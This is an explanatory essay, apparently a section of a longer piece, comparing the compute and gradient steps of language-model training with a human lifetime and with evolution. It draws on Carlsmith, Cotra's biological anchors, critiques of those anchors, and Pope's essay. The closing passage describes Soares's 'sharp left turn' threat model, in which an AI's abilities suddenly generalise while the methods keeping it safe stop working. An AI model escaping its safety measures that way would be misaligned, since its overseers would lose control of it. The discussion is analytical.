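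A simulation also has to work out when each neuron fires. There are far fewer neurons than synapses, but the program may have to update each neuron every millisecond. A fairly simple neuron model by Izhikevich takes 13 FLOP per millisecond for each neuron, or about 10^15 FLOP/s for 100 billion neurons. The classic Hodgkin-Huxley model, which tracks the flow of ions through the membrane, takes about 10^17 FLOP/s. Carlsmith thinks the Hodgkin-Huxley model is probably more detailed than necessary.

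The true number could still be outside this range. If every synapse needed 1 FLOP per millisecond whether or not a spike arrived, synapses alone would take 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s. Beniaguev and colleagues trained an artificial network to reproduce a detailed simulation of a single cortical neuron, and it used about 10 million FLOP per millisecond. At that rate, a whole brain would need 10^21 FLOP/s. The number could also be lower, because neurons often duplicate each other's signals. About ten variables may capture most of the activity of a local network of thousands of neurons, so simulating every neuron may be unnecessary.

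A second method starts from a task that computers already do. EfficientNet-B2, a program that names the object in a photograph roughly as well as a person, uses about 10^9 FLOP per picture. People can recognise about ten pictures a second, and the program needs 10^10 FLOP/s to keep up. Scaling this to a whole brain requires two guesses. In Carlsmith's middle case, the task occupies 1 percent of the visual cortex, or 0.01 to 0.1 percent of the brain, and a program as reliable as human vision would need 100 times the computation:

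10^10 FLOP/s × 100 ÷ (0.0001 to 0.001) = 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s

Other guesses range from 10^13 to 3 × 10^17. This roughly matches the result from counting synapses, but the agreement is weak evidence because Carlsmith admits that one of the correction factors had no real basis. Carlsmith also wonders whether the question makes sense, comparing it to asking what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow automates.

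The brain's energy supply suggests an upper limit on how much computation it can do per second. According to Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information at body temperature releases at least about 3 × 10^-21 joules of heat. The brain runs on about 20 watts, enough for at most 7 × 10^21 erasures a second. An ordinary computer erases at least one bit per FLOP, so with the same power it could not exceed 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s. In theory, a brain could compute without erasing bits, and the limit would not apply. But a single spike in the cortex releases more than ten billion times the minimum heat for erasing one bit, so the brain seems to be far less efficient than that.

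The fourth method compares how quickly brains and computers move information. One way of applying it gave 10^14 FLOP/s or less and another gave at least 10^16 FLOP/s. Carlsmith put little weight on this method.

Carlsmith concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough for a computer to perform tasks as well as the human brain, and that the chance of needing more than 10^21 FLOP/s is less than 10 percent. Neuroscientists have no consensus on this.

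### The lifetime anchor

Carlsmith's colleague Ajeya Cotra used this work in a 2020 draft report that forecast when AI might transform the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. One of Cotra's reference points, the lifetime anchor, is the number of operations a brain performs while growing up. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, explains in a 2022 summary that Cotra counted from birth to age 32, which is about a billion seconds:

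10^15 FLOP/s × 10^9 seconds = 10^24 FLOP

Counting only the first 18 years of life, or 5.7 × 10^8 seconds, gives 5.7 × 10^23 FLOP at 10^15 FLOP/s, compared with 10^24 for 32 years. Leaving out eight hours of sleep a night reduces the 18-year total to 3.8 × 10^23, although a sleeping brain is still active and may well be replaying the day. Together, these choices change the result by less than a factor of three. The uncertainty about the brain's computing speed matters far more. The 32-year total is 10^22 FLOP at 10^13 FLOP/s and 10^26 FLOP at 10^17 FLOP/s.

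Cotra adjusted the raw 10^24 upward for the forecast. Epoch AI's summary gives a starting figure of about 10^27 and a final median of about 10^28, roughly 10,000 times the brain's own figure. The increase was partly to account for what evolution had already built into the brain before birth, and partly because human inventions tend to be less efficient than their natural counterparts.

Even after this increase, Cotra gave the lifetime anchor a weight of only 5 percent. If so little computation were enough, someone would probably have paid for it already. A training run the size of the one for AlphaStar, DeepMind's 2019 system for the video game StarCraft II, would also have had a substantial chance of producing world-changing AI. The evolution anchor, at about 10^41 FLOP, received 10 percent. Most of the weight, 65 percent, went to estimates based on how much data existing methods would need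 to train a model as computationally powerful as a brain. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective on the forecast, describes the anchors as "intuitively compelling guesses" that Cotra combined into a weighted average.

The raw figure is better for comparing a training run with a childhood, because the adjusted figure already includes a judgement about how much evolution contributed. That is one of the questions the comparison is meant to help answer.

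### Counting a model's operations

For a language model, two numbers are enough for a good estimate. When the model processes a token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, or 2 FLOP. Calculating the gradient takes about 4 more, because the program has to work out how the error depends on each parameter and also on the signals passing between layers. That makes 6 FLOP per parameter per token:

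training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

For GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, that comes to about 3.2 × 10^23 FLOP.

Many recent models need one correction. In a mixture-of-experts model, the parameters form separate blocks, called experts, and a small routing network sends each token to only a few of them. The others do no work on that token, so only the active parameters count. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, that means 49 billion:

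6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion ≈ 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP

Using all 1.6 trillion parameters would make the result 33 times too high. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025, has 32 billion active parameters and was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, so the same calculation gives about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model has no experts and uses all 405 billion parameters on every token. Training it therefore took 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly four times as many as DeepSeek's model, even though it used less than half as much text.

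The rule omits some operations, such as comparing each token with the others in a long input. It also leaves out reinforcement learning when applied only to the pretraining corpus. Generating a token takes 2 FLOP per active parameter and training on it takes 6, so doing both for the 10 trillion tokens in the earlier invented example would increase DeepSeek's total by 3.9 × 10^24 FLOP, or 40 percent.

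When a developer keeps these two numbers secret, outsiders can instead estimate the total FLOP by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and the length of the run. For example, 100,000 chips that can each do 10^15 FLOP/s, running at 40 percent of full speed, would perform 5 × 10^26 FLOP in about 145 days. Carlsmith's central estimate for the human brain is also 10^15 FLOP/s, so the whole run would equal about 16,000 years of brain activity, or the first 32 years of 500 people's lives.

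That is about the size of the largest training runs with well-known estimates. Outside estimates put GPT-4, from 2023, at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP and xAI's Grok 4, from 2025, at about 5 × 10^26. The strongest models of 2026 may have used more.

### When training runs passed a lifetime

The table gives each training run's operations as a multiple of the 32-year lifetime anchor, for low, central and high estimates of the brain's speed. With an 18-year anchor, the multiples would be about 1.8 times as large.

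| Model | Training FLOP | Brain at 10^13 FLOP/s | Brain at 10^15 FLOP/s | Brain at 10^17 FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3.2 × 10^23 | 32 | 0.32 | 0.003 |
| PaLM (2022) | 2.5 × 10^24 | 250 | 2.5 | 0.025 |
| GPT-4 (2023, outside estimate) | 2 × 10^25 | 2,000 | 20 | 0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 3.6 × 10^25 | 3,600 | 36 | 0.36 |
| Kimi K2 (2025) | 3 × 10^24 | 300 | 3 | 0.03 |
| Grok 4 (2025, outside estimate) | 5 × 10^26 | 50,000 | 500 | 5 |
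| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) | 9.7 × 10^24 | 970 | 9.7 | 0.1 |

On the central estimate, training runs passed the lifetime anchor between GPT-3 in 2020 and Google's PaLM in 2022. Epoch AI puts PaLM's total at 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP. If the brain does only 10^13 FLOP/s, GPT-3 had already far exceeded the anchor. If the brain does 10^17 FLOP/s, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 fell short, and a run the size of Grok 4's is the first in the table to exceed a lifetime.

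So the largest run here used between 5 and 50,000 times as much compute as a human lifetime. That ratio would drop below one if the brain did more than 5 × 10^17 FLOP/s. At 10^21 FLOP/s, a lifetime would come to 10^30 FLOP, or 2,000 times as much as Grok 4's training.

DeepSeek's corpus has about 120,000 times as many words as a person encounters by age 18 at Patel's rate, but on the central estimate its training run used only about 17 times as many operations as that person's brain has performed by that age. The brain therefore performs about 2.7 × 10^15 FLOP per word, some 7,000 times as many as the roughly 4 × 10^11 FLOP per word in DeepSeek's training run.

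Most of the brain's operations have nothing to do with words, but if only 1 percent of them served language, the brain would still perform about 70 times as many operations per word as the training run. People may need less text partly because their brains do more computation on each sentence.

### How much of the brain's work is learning

It may seem unfair to count everything a child's brain does as training, because the brain also has to see, keep its balance and move a body, while a training run serves only to improve a model.

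Carlsmith's estimates allow from less than 1 to 100 FLOP per synaptic event for learning, about the same range as for transmitting the signal, so learning could be a tiny part of the total or most of it. Energy use suggests that learning's share is less than half. Lennie estimated that firing, recovering from firing and keeping neurons ready to fire use more than half of the energy in the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, which leaves the rest for learning and everything else. Some physical changes are also slow. In adult mice, only 3 to 5 percent of dendritic spines, the tiny bumps on neurons where many synapses sit, disappeared and formed over two weeks.

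If learning is a tenth of the brain's operations, a lifetime of learning comes to 10^23 FLOP instead of 10^24. But a fair comparison would also count only the model's learning operations. Of the 6 FLOP per parameter per token used in training, 2 go into making the prediction and 4 into computing how to correct it. Excluding the predictions would be odd, because the model learns from their errors. Much of the brain's ordinary activity is probably necessary for learning in the same way.

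It makes more sense to leave out the parts of the brain that do unrelated jobs. The best candidate is the cerebellum, which is important for movement and contains about 80 percent of the brain's neurons. A few people are born without one, and some reports describe only mild effects on their intelligence. But the cerebellum makes up only about 10 percent of the brain's mass and uses less than 10 percent of its energy, so excluding it might not reduce the number of operations by much. Any reduction would lower the lifetime figure and make the training run larger by comparison.

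### Whether a FLOP in a brain is worth a FLOP on a chip

The other objection is harder to answer, because it could shift the comparison in either direction. Carlsmith's figure is an amount of computation that would probably be enough to do what a brain does, and Carlsmith does not call it the brain's equivalent. The brain may have no operation count of its own to compare with a training run, just as a steel bridge contains no number of bricks, even if one could estimate how many bricks would be enough to build a bridge across the same river.

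Counting parts can greatly overestimate computing power, even for a machine that engineers fully understand. The V100, a computer chip, has about 20 billion transistors and runs at about a billion cycles a second. Someone who did not know how it worked might assume 1 FLOP per transistor per cycle and estimate 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s. The chip delivers about 10^14 FLOP/s, so the estimate is 200,000 times too high. If counting synapses overestimates the brain's computation by the same factor, a human lifetime comes to only 5 × 10^18 FLOP, and GPT-3's training used about 60,000 times as much.

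Nobody knows whether synapses are like transistors in this respect. Brains are certainly inefficient at some tasks. Multiplying two long numbers in your head, for example, takes an enormous number of spikes, while a chip can do it in a single operation. But the physics and chemistry of living cells may also do useful work that uses almost none of a brain's resources and would take a digital computer a great many operations to imitate.

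A working simulation of even a very simple animal would help show which details matter. The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. When Carlsmith wrote in 2020, no simulated worm behaved like a real one across a wide range of situations.

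## Operations over the evolution of brains

A newborn's brain is already the product of evolution, so the operations of one lifetime may leave out most of what it took to make a human mind. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (TAI stands for transformative AI), Cotra (2020) accounted for evolution with a second reference point, the evolution anchor. It is an estimate of the operations that all nervous systems have performed since the first neurons, about 10^41 FLOP, or 10^17 times the lifetime anchor.

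### From worms to 10^41

The estimate multiplies the length of time nervous systems have existed by the number of animals alive at any moment and the number of operations each one performs per second.

Virtually all animals have neurons, so Cotra dated the first nervous systems to when animals split from other complex life, about 600 million years, or roughly 10^16 seconds, ago. Cotra based the number of animals on nematodes, tiny roundworms that live almost everywhere. Estimates of how many are alive at once range from 10^20 to 10^22, and Cotra used 10^21. Cotra assumed 10^4 FLOP/s per worm, which is about what one event per synapse per second would require in *C. elegans*, a nematode with about 7,500 synapses.

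10^21 animals × 10^4 FLOP/s = 10^25 FLOP/s

10^25 FLOP/s × 10^16 seconds = 10^41 FLOP

Cotra treated the average ancestor as the size of a worm because small animals have probably been about as numerous as they are now throughout the evolution of brains. Seven billion people at 10^15 FLOP/s each perform 7 × 10^24 FLOP/s, slightly less than the nematodes, and there have been billions of people for only two centuries.

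The time factor is a little low. Six hundred million years is 1.9 × 10^16 seconds, and the "~1 billion years" that Cotra mentions a few lines later is 3.2 × 10^16. Correcting this would at most triple the total, which matters little because the number of worms could be off by a factor of ten in either direction. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, by the blogger Scott Alexander, gives the anchor as 10^45, which is 10,000 times the 10^41 in Cotra's report and in Alexander's earlier Astral Codex Ten review, *Biological Anchors*.

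### Which animals, and since when

Cotra spent less time on this anchor than on any of the others, and each factor leaves room for very different choices.

The estimate of 10^4 FLOP/s may be too low, because most neurons in *C. elegans* signal through gradual changes in voltage instead of spikes, and counting one event a second may miss much of what they do. If every synapse needed 1 FLOP per millisecond, a worm would need 7.5 million FLOP/s and the total would be nearly 10^44 FLOP.

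The assumed number of animals could be far too high. Nematodes stand in for our small early ancestors, but 10^21 is the population of all nematodes, which include more than 25,000 named species. Selection within one species has little effect on the brains of another. If our ancestors' species made up an equal share of that population, it would have had 4 × 10^16 members, and the total would drop to 4 × 10^36. But someone rerunning evolution from the start couldn't know which species would lead to humans, which is a reason to count them all.

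The starting date matters even more. Suppose the count begins when the human line split from that of chimpanzees, some 6 million years ago, and includes only members of that line. This calculation is not Cotra's, and the population of 100,000 is a round guess:

10^5 individuals × 10^15 FLOP/s × 2 × 10^14 seconds = 2 × 10^34 FLOP

This figure is 5 million times smaller than the evolution anchor. (The earliest members of the line had brains about a third the size of ours, but that difference doesn't matter at this precision.) The smaller figure suits the question of what turned an ape into a human, but it is a less suitable comparison for a language model, which starts with random parameters rather than an ape's brain.

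The 7 billion people in Cotra's calculation would perform those 2 × 10^34 operations in about 90 years. Human brains have not evolved noticeably in the past 90 years, but brain size tripled when the same number of operations was spread over 6 million years. So the number of operations is a poor guide to how much evolution took place.

The count could also start before the first neurons. Cotra notes that for the simplest ancestors, simulating the DNA might take more computation than simulating the nervous system.

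### The cost of a world

The researcher Nuño Sempere objected that anyone who reran evolution on a computer would also have to simulate the environment that nervous systems respond to, and that Cotra's total leaves out this computation.

In *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, Ahuja and Schmidt collected criticisms of the anchor and tried to estimate the size of each. They used two of Sempere's examples. Running hardware for the video game Minecraft, at about 5 × 10^11 FLOP/s, for 10^16 seconds adds 5 × 10^27 FLOP, and a supercomputer simulation of the atmosphere adds 4 × 10^29 FLOP. Both are negligible next to the anchor's 10^41 FLOP.

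But both figures assume a single simulation for the whole planet, and a worm lives among soil grains and bacteria that no weather model includes. If each of the 10^21 worms needed a separate simulation that took as much compute as Minecraft, the total would be 5 × 10^48 FLOP. The blogger Meandering Moose estimated 10^60 FLOP by assuming 1 FLOP per atom per second. Ahuja and Schmidt think even that rate is much too low for a real molecular simulation.

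These numbers matter for estimating how much compute a rerun of evolution would take, but they matter much less for a comparison with language models. The environment was already there for evolution, just as the text is already there for a training run. DeepSeek's 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP doesn't include anything that the people who wrote its corpus did to learn about the world.

### A limit from sunlight

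Another way to check the anchor is to ask how much computation the Earth's energy could have paid for. Ahuja and Schmidt describe an estimate by the researcher Ege Erdil, who started from the roughly 4 × 10^24 joules that the Earth receives from the Sun each year. By Landauer's principle, that could pay for at most 10^47 bit erasures a year at the temperature of outer space. Erdil cut this by about 11 orders of magnitude, because the Earth is warmer than space, a FLOP takes many erasures, physical systems work far above the theoretical minimum, and most sunlight does nothing for evolution. The remaining 10^36 FLOP a year gives 10^45 over a billion years. (Alexander's 10^45 may be a mix-up with this figure.)

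Ahuja and Schmidt replaced Landauer's principle with the efficiency of the human body, dividing the energy in a person's food by the number of operations the person's brain performs. A joule of sunlight falling on the Earth surely produces less computation, on average, than a joule of food in a human, so applying the human rate to all the sunlight should give an upper limit. They put this limit at about 2 × 10^40 FLOP, a fifth of Cotra's figure.

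That limit is hard to reproduce. A body uses about 100 watts, so if its brain performs 10^15 FLOP/s, each FLOP uses 10^-13 joules. A billion years of sunlight is 4 × 10^33 joules, enough for 4 × 10^46 FLOP. This is 2 million times the published limit, which must come from other inputs or further reductions. Ahuja and Schmidt published the work as a draft and warned that it might not be fully fact-checked, so the draft is weak evidence that Cotra's figure is too high.

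### The planets where evolution failed

Evolution produced human intelligence on Earth, but people could only find themselves on a planet where it did. This is an anthropic argument, meaning one about what observers are bound to see. If evolution fails to produce such intelligence on nearly every planet, the operations on Earth cover only one very lucky attempt, and anyone repeating the process should expect to need enough operations for the failed attempts too.

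In principle the correction could be huge. The economist Robin Hanson has a model of how civilisations arise, and its middle scenario has one expansionist civilisation for every 10^20 planets. Multiplying Cotra's figure by 10^20 gives 10^61 FLOP.

One reply is that running one planet for longer works much better than running many planets. In Hanson's model, intelligent life has to get through several "hard steps", each of which would usually take far longer than a planet stays habitable. When success is unlikely, the chance of completing *n* such steps in a time *T* grows as

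chance of success ∝ T^n

Hanson estimates that there were about six hard steps. Doubling the time would then make success 64 times as likely, so making up for odds of 1 in 10^20 would take about 2,000 times as long, rather than 10^20 times. This shrinks the correction from 20 orders of magnitude to a little over three. With only three hard steps, the correction would be nearly seven orders of magnitude. Ahuja and Schmidt report Erdil's conclusion that it is probably no more than six.

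Erdil also gives a reason to make no correction. In Hanson's model, the hard steps that succeeded should be spaced about evenly through the history of life, hundreds of millions of years apart. If the abilities that matter for general intelligence appeared within the last 10 million years, they came too quickly to be a hard step. This argument seems reasonable for whatever separates humans from other apes, but it is weaker for the much older learning abilities that humans share with mice and crows. Both replies also depend on Hanson's model being roughly right.

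### What selection can use

Our ancestors took in far more data than any training corpus contains. With 100,000 members alive at a time, the human line lived through a combined 2 × 10^19 seconds over 6 million years. If they were awake for two thirds of that time and their optic nerves carried 10^7 bits a second, they took in about 1.3 × 10^26 bits, more than 100 billion times the size of DeepSeek's corpus.

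Hardly any of what individuals learned during their lives reached the genome, because selection responds only to surviving offspring. If a woman a million years ago raised three children instead of two, only the additional child affected selection, however much she had learned about antelope or berries. Even that child's survival is little evidence about her genes if it was due to a wet year.

At 25 years per generation, the human line comes to about 25 billion lives. Each life is one trial for selection, and it takes about 8 × 10^23 FLOP, close to the lifetime anchor. DeepSeek's training program scores the model on every token, at a cost of about 3 × 10^11 FLOP. So the human line used nearly 3 trillion times as many operations per trial, and had about 1,300 times fewer trials than DeepSeek's corpus has tokens. Counting from the first neurons reverses the second comparison. If a worm lives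 for about 12 days, Cotra's figures imply 10^31 lives. (How much a genome can gain from one generation of such trials is a separate calculation.)

Cotra gives two reasons why engineers should be able to do better than this. First, animal population sizes depend on food and space, so they were probably much larger than an efficient search would need. Second, survival is a noisy test of intelligence, while an artificial environment could test the desired ability directly. The researcher Marius Hobbhahn thought the anchor deserved a weight of 3 percent in the forecast instead of Cotra's 10 percent, because he considered evolutionary methods so inefficient.

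The operations within each life shouldn't be dismissed as waste, though. Cotra suspected that evolution's most valuable product was the ability to learn quickly, which is slow to test because animals need time to learn something before their ability can be compared. Another of Cotra's estimates, which assumed a network somewhat larger than a brain trained on tasks lasting about a year each, came to 10^38 FLOP, only three orders of magnitude below the evolution anchor.

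GPT-3 is evidence against the need for such long trials, because it developed some in-context learning even though it was scored on each token during training. Cotra knew of this in 2020 but thought a person could do GPT-3's tasks in under a minute from the description alone, without learning anything new.

### Where a training run falls

The two anchors are 17 orders of magnitude apart. The table uses the central estimate of the brain's speed and the outside estimate of 5 × 10^26 FLOP for Grok 4.

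| Quantity | FLOP | Centimetres above the lifetime anchor | Multiple of Grok 4's training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime anchor | 10^24 | 0 | 0.002 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 9.7 × 10^24 | 1.0 | 0.02 |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | 2.7 | 1 |
| Human line since the split from chimpanzees | 2 × 10^34 | 10.3 | 40 million |
| Ahuja and Schmidt's upper limit | 2 × 10^40 | 16.3 | 4 × 10^13 |
| Evolution anchor | 10^41 | 17 | 2 × 10^14 |
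| Erdil's energy estimate | 10^45 | 21 | 2 × 10^18 |

On a logarithmic scale, Grok 4's training run is about a sixth of the way from the lifetime anchor to the evolution anchor, or a quarter of the way to the human-line figure. Assuming a brain speed of 10^13 or 10^17 FLOP/s would lower or raise the lifetime anchor by a factor of 100, but the run would still be much closer to a lifetime than to evolution.

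No foreseeable training run will reach the upper end of the range, 10^41 operations. A chip that does 10^15 FLOP/s on 1,000 watts would need 10^29 joules to perform that many, which is as much energy as the Earth receives from the sun in 25,000 years.

The gap does show that an AI system can acquire some impressive abilities with far fewer operations than evolution used. Cotra pointed out that AlphaStar's training run matched less than a second of evolutionary history, so by operations alone it should have been no more capable than the first tiny jellyfish-like animals. Ahuja and Schmidt made the same point about GPT-4. If worms together perform 10^25 FLOP/s, DeepSeek's training run equals about one second of their activity and Grok 4's equals 50 seconds.

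However, a language model learns from text that evolved brains produced. It may need so few operations because it can copy some of evolution's results without repeating the process that led to them. AlphaStar also began by imitating human games, so it doesn't show whether this explanation is right.

Training compute near the lifetime anchor does not mean that training works like childhood. A supercomputer that models the climate at 10^18 FLOP/s for 12 days also performs 10^24 operations, though its computation does not resemble a child's development.

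### Yudkowsky's objection and the record of the forecast

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rejected the whole method. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), he argued that the number of operations in a biological process provides no information about how many an engineered one will need. Nobody would predict that human-level AI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with the brain's 20 watts, because chips and brains obviously use energy in very different ways. Yudkowsky argued that they will also use computation in different ways, and that the two uses seem comparable only because people understand neither.

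Yudkowsky's main example was Hans Moravec, a roboticist who predicted in 1988 that human-level AI would come by 2010, when computers would match a brain at 10^13 FLOP/s. Computers reached that speed in 2008 without producing human-level AI. Under Cotra's method, the prediction failed because Moravec counted only the operations for running a mind and not those for training one. Yudkowsky argued that this omission showed how little Moravec knew about how such a system would work, and that Cotra was in the same position.

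Holden Karnofsky, who led the foundation that commissioned the forecast, defended a more modest use of it. His *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* treats the anchors as limits on when AI might arrive, and his *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* adds that the argument doesn't assume today's methods will be the ones that succeed. If evolution found intelligence by a wasteful search, engineers with the same amount of computation should do at least as well. This is a better use for a number as rough as 10^41, but the objections about simulated environments and failed planets also weaken it the most, since they imply that the limit could be too low.

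Cotra's forecast gave a 50 percent chance of transformative AI by 2052. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander judges that date implausibly late and traces most of the error to its estimate of algorithmic progress. Cotra's estimates of how much companies would spend and how fast computing would get cheaper were close. But Cotra expected better algorithms to make training about 30 percent more efficient each year, and the actual gain was about 200 percent a year. The low figure came mainly from one paper on image recognition, whose rate of progress Cotra had adjusted downward.

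The forecast implied that computing power and efficiency combined would grow 3.6 times a year, but they actually grew 10.7 times a year. Over five years, that difference compounds to a factor of more than 200. When the analyst John Crox put the measured rates into a later version of the model, its predicted date moved from 2043 to 2030.

Yudkowsky had expected some new method to overtake the one Cotra was extrapolating. Alexander finds that no such shift had happened by 2026, although Yudkowsky was right that the forecast dates were too late. The anchors had little to do with the error. According to Alexander, keeping only the anchor for a brain-sized network trained on tasks of hours to days barely changes the result, because the very high and very low anchors cancel out. The forecast would therefore have been about as far off without the evolution anchor.

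## Counting steps: gradient updates, generations and changes in the brain

Measured in operations, a training run is close to a human lifetime and far short of human evolution. Counting steps almost reverses this result. A model's steps are gradient updates and a species' steps are generations of selection, but nobody has a good definition of a step for a brain.

### Gradient steps

To find the number of gradient steps in a run, divide the training data by the batch size:

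steps = tokens ÷ tokens per batch

Moonshot AI kept Kimi K2's batch at 67 million tokens throughout pretraining, according to its *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025), so the calculation is simple:

15.5 trillion ÷ 67 million ≈ 231,000 steps

Many developers start with small batches and enlarge them during training. For those runs, dividing the total number of tokens by the largest batch gives a minimum number of steps, such as the 350,000 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. *DeepSeek-V4* also describes a smaller model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which trained on slightly less text but took at least 424,000 steps because its largest batch was smaller, at 75.5 million tokens.

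Meta has published its whole schedule for Llama 3.1, which Li, Bu and Xu (2026), in *Towards joint scaling laws with optimal batch size schedules*, list with those of other large models. Apart from a brief start with smaller batches, Meta used 8 million tokens per batch for the first 2.87 trillion of its 15.6 trillion tokens and 16 million for the other 12.7 trillion:

2.87 trillion ÷ 8 million + 12.7 trillion ÷ 16 million ≈ 1.15 million steps

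*K2-Horizon* (2026), from a team at a university in Abu Dhabi, reports the actual step counts for six open models (unrelated to Kimi K2). The largest was pretrained for 450,000 steps on 15.1 trillion tokens. Four smaller ones were each trained for 1.1 million steps on 21.9 trillion tokens. The smallest was trained for 600,000 steps on 5 trillion tokens, which is more steps than the largest model on a third of the text.

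Training steps have increased much less than training text because batches have also grown. Dante's *Divine Comedy* is about 125,000 tokens long, and *The Life of a Token* (2026) puts one GPT-3 batch at about 26 copies of the poem. One of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's largest batches would hold about 755 copies. GPT-3 trained for roughly 94,000 steps. DeepSeek-V4-Pro used 110 times as much text as GPT-3 but took only about four times as many steps.

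Step counts for reinforcement learning are rarer. DeepSeek reported that R1-Zero, an experimental reasoning model from 2025, took 10,400 steps, each based on 16 attempts at each of 32 problems. R1-Zero started from DeepSeek-V3, which was pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens in batches of up to 63 million, so pretraining took at least 235,000 steps. Reinforcement learning therefore added about 4 percent to the step count. For the largest K2-Horizon model, the total would be unclear even with a complete log, because the team trained five specialist copies separately and then merged their parameters.

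### Generations

Selection adjusts a species roughly once per generation. The population corresponds to the training batch, since many individuals contribute to one small shift in the gene pool. If humans split from chimpanzees 6 million years ago and a generation lasts 25 years, there have been 240,000 generations since the split. Dates between 5.5 and 7 million years ago give 220,000 to 280,000.

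The number of generations since the first neurons depends on how quickly our early ancestors bred, which nobody knows. If the average generation over 600 million years lasted five years, there were 120 million generations. If it lasted one year, there were 600 million, and if it lasted 12 days, as for a small worm, there were 18 billion. Slow-breeding ancestors came late and hardly affect the total. Sixty million years of primates, at five years per generation, would add only 12 million.

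### Updates in one brain

Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, made the best-known count for a brain in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. The essay won first prize in a 2023 contest held by Open Philanthropy, the foundation that had commissioned Cotra's forecast. Pope assumed two updates a second for 20 years:

2 × 6.3 × 10^8 seconds ≈ 1.26 billion updates

Pope rounds this to 1.2 billion and calls the rate conservative, but doesn't derive it from any measurement. That would be hard to do, because the brain changes without pausing, whereas each gradient step finishes before the next starts. One synapse may strengthen within seconds while another needs hours to build the proteins for a lasting change, and the person can go on talking during both.

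Other definitions of an update give very different totals. If the brain updates once a night, when sleep consolidates the day's memories, 20 years contain 7,300 updates. If every signal at a synapse counts, because any of them might strengthen or weaken it, Carlsmith's range of 10^13 to 10^15 events a second gives between 6 × 10^21 and 6 × 10^23 updates, which is 18 to 20 orders of magnitude more.

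Counting changes to single connections doesn't help much either, because the brain's total depends on how often we assume a synapse changes. DeepSeek's training program adjusted 1.6 trillion parameters at least 350,000 times, which makes at least 5.6 × 10^17 changes. A brain with 10^14 synapses would make about as many in 20 years if each synapse changed once a day, and over a thousand times as many if each changed once a minute.

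### What doubling the batch does

With Pope's figure for the brain, the steps line up as follows.

| Learner | One step | Number of steps |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | Gradient step | 231,000 |
| Human line since the split from chimpanzees | Generation | 220,000 to 280,000 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Gradient step | At least 350,000 |
| Largest K2-Horizon model | Gradient step | 450,000 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Gradient step | 1.15 million |
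| One brain to age 20, on Pope's count | Half a second of life | 1.2 billion |
| Animal line since the first neurons | Generation | 120 million to 18 billion |

Kimi K2's training took about as many gradient updates as there have been generations in the human line. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's took somewhat more, though about 3,400 times fewer than Pope's estimate of the changes in one brain. By number of steps, then, a training run is much closer to recent human evolution than to a childhood. The table also shows about as many steps in one childhood as in the entire history of animals, which is a reason to be suspicious of its step counts.

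Doubling the batch size halves the number of steps, while the text, the parameters and the number of operations stay the same. If the step count measured something important about what kind of process training is, doubling the batch size should make training a noticeably different process.

The K2-Horizon team faced almost exactly this choice. They had planned to train their largest model on batches of 67 million tokens, close to DeepSeek-V3's, which would have meant 225,000 steps. They then tested halving the batch on three small models, and the final training loss fell by 3 to 5 percent. On text the models had not trained on, the gain was about 1 percent or less, and one of the three did very slightly worse. The team chose 34 million tokens per batch, which gave 450,000 steps. This moved the step count from the low end of the range for the human line to nearly twice that figure, for an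 expected improvement of around 1 percent.

Steps do matter to some extent. A batch is a sample, and the gradient computed from it is an estimate of the slope that all the text would give. Li and colleagues model the expected squared length of this estimated gradient as at most

G² + X ÷ B

where G is the size of the true slope, X measures how much individual examples disagree about it, and B is the batch size. When B equals X ÷ G², noise and signal are equally large. At ten times that size, noise is only a tenth of the signal. Doubling the batch again removes half of the little noise that is left, and the model gets half as many chances to correct its course. That is why very large batches do worse on the same amount of text.

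Larger batches, however, keep more chips busy at once. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes test versions of the Japanese model trained on 400 billion tokens with batch-size settings of 1,024, 512 and 256. Each reduction improved the results, but the developers chose 512 because 256 would have used their chips inefficiently. So the number of steps in a run partly reflects how many chips the developer wanted to use.

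Steps within one run can also use different amounts of text. *Project Greenhouse* (2026) doubled the batch size three times during pretraining, from 262,144 tokens to 2,097,152, because a small sample gives a good enough estimate of how to change an untrained model's weights. Each step at the end of the run therefore used eight times as much text as a step at the start.

Even the large gap in steps between a training run and a brain depends on the batch size. Split into batches of about 26,000 tokens, DeepSeek's corpus would take 1.2 billion steps, the same as Pope's figure for a childhood. Batches that small are impractical for a model this large, though OpenAI started GPT-3's training with batches of 32,000 tokens. Training on one token per batch would take 33 trillion steps, and putting the whole corpus in one batch would take a single step, which would teach the model almost nothing.

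Counting generations in biology has a similar problem, because the count doesn't measure how much a lineage has evolved. Over 6 million years, the human line went through 240,000 generations. A lineage of mice with four generations a year would go through 24 million in the same time, but this doesn't mean that the mice would evolve a hundred times as much.

### A billion steps, then deletion

In the essay, Pope compares two loops inside evolution to answer an argument about how suddenly AI might improve, not to decide whether a training run has as many steps as evolution.

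The argument comes from Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who coined the phrase "sharp left turn" for a moment when an AI system's abilities suddenly spread to many new areas while the methods that had kept it safe stop working. He cites human history as a precedent. Brains evolved for hundreds of millions of years, and then humans went from farming to spaceflight in about 12,000 years, or 480 generations, with little further genetic change. If training is an outer loop like evolution, it might also produce an inner learner that suddenly starts to improve much faster than training improves it.

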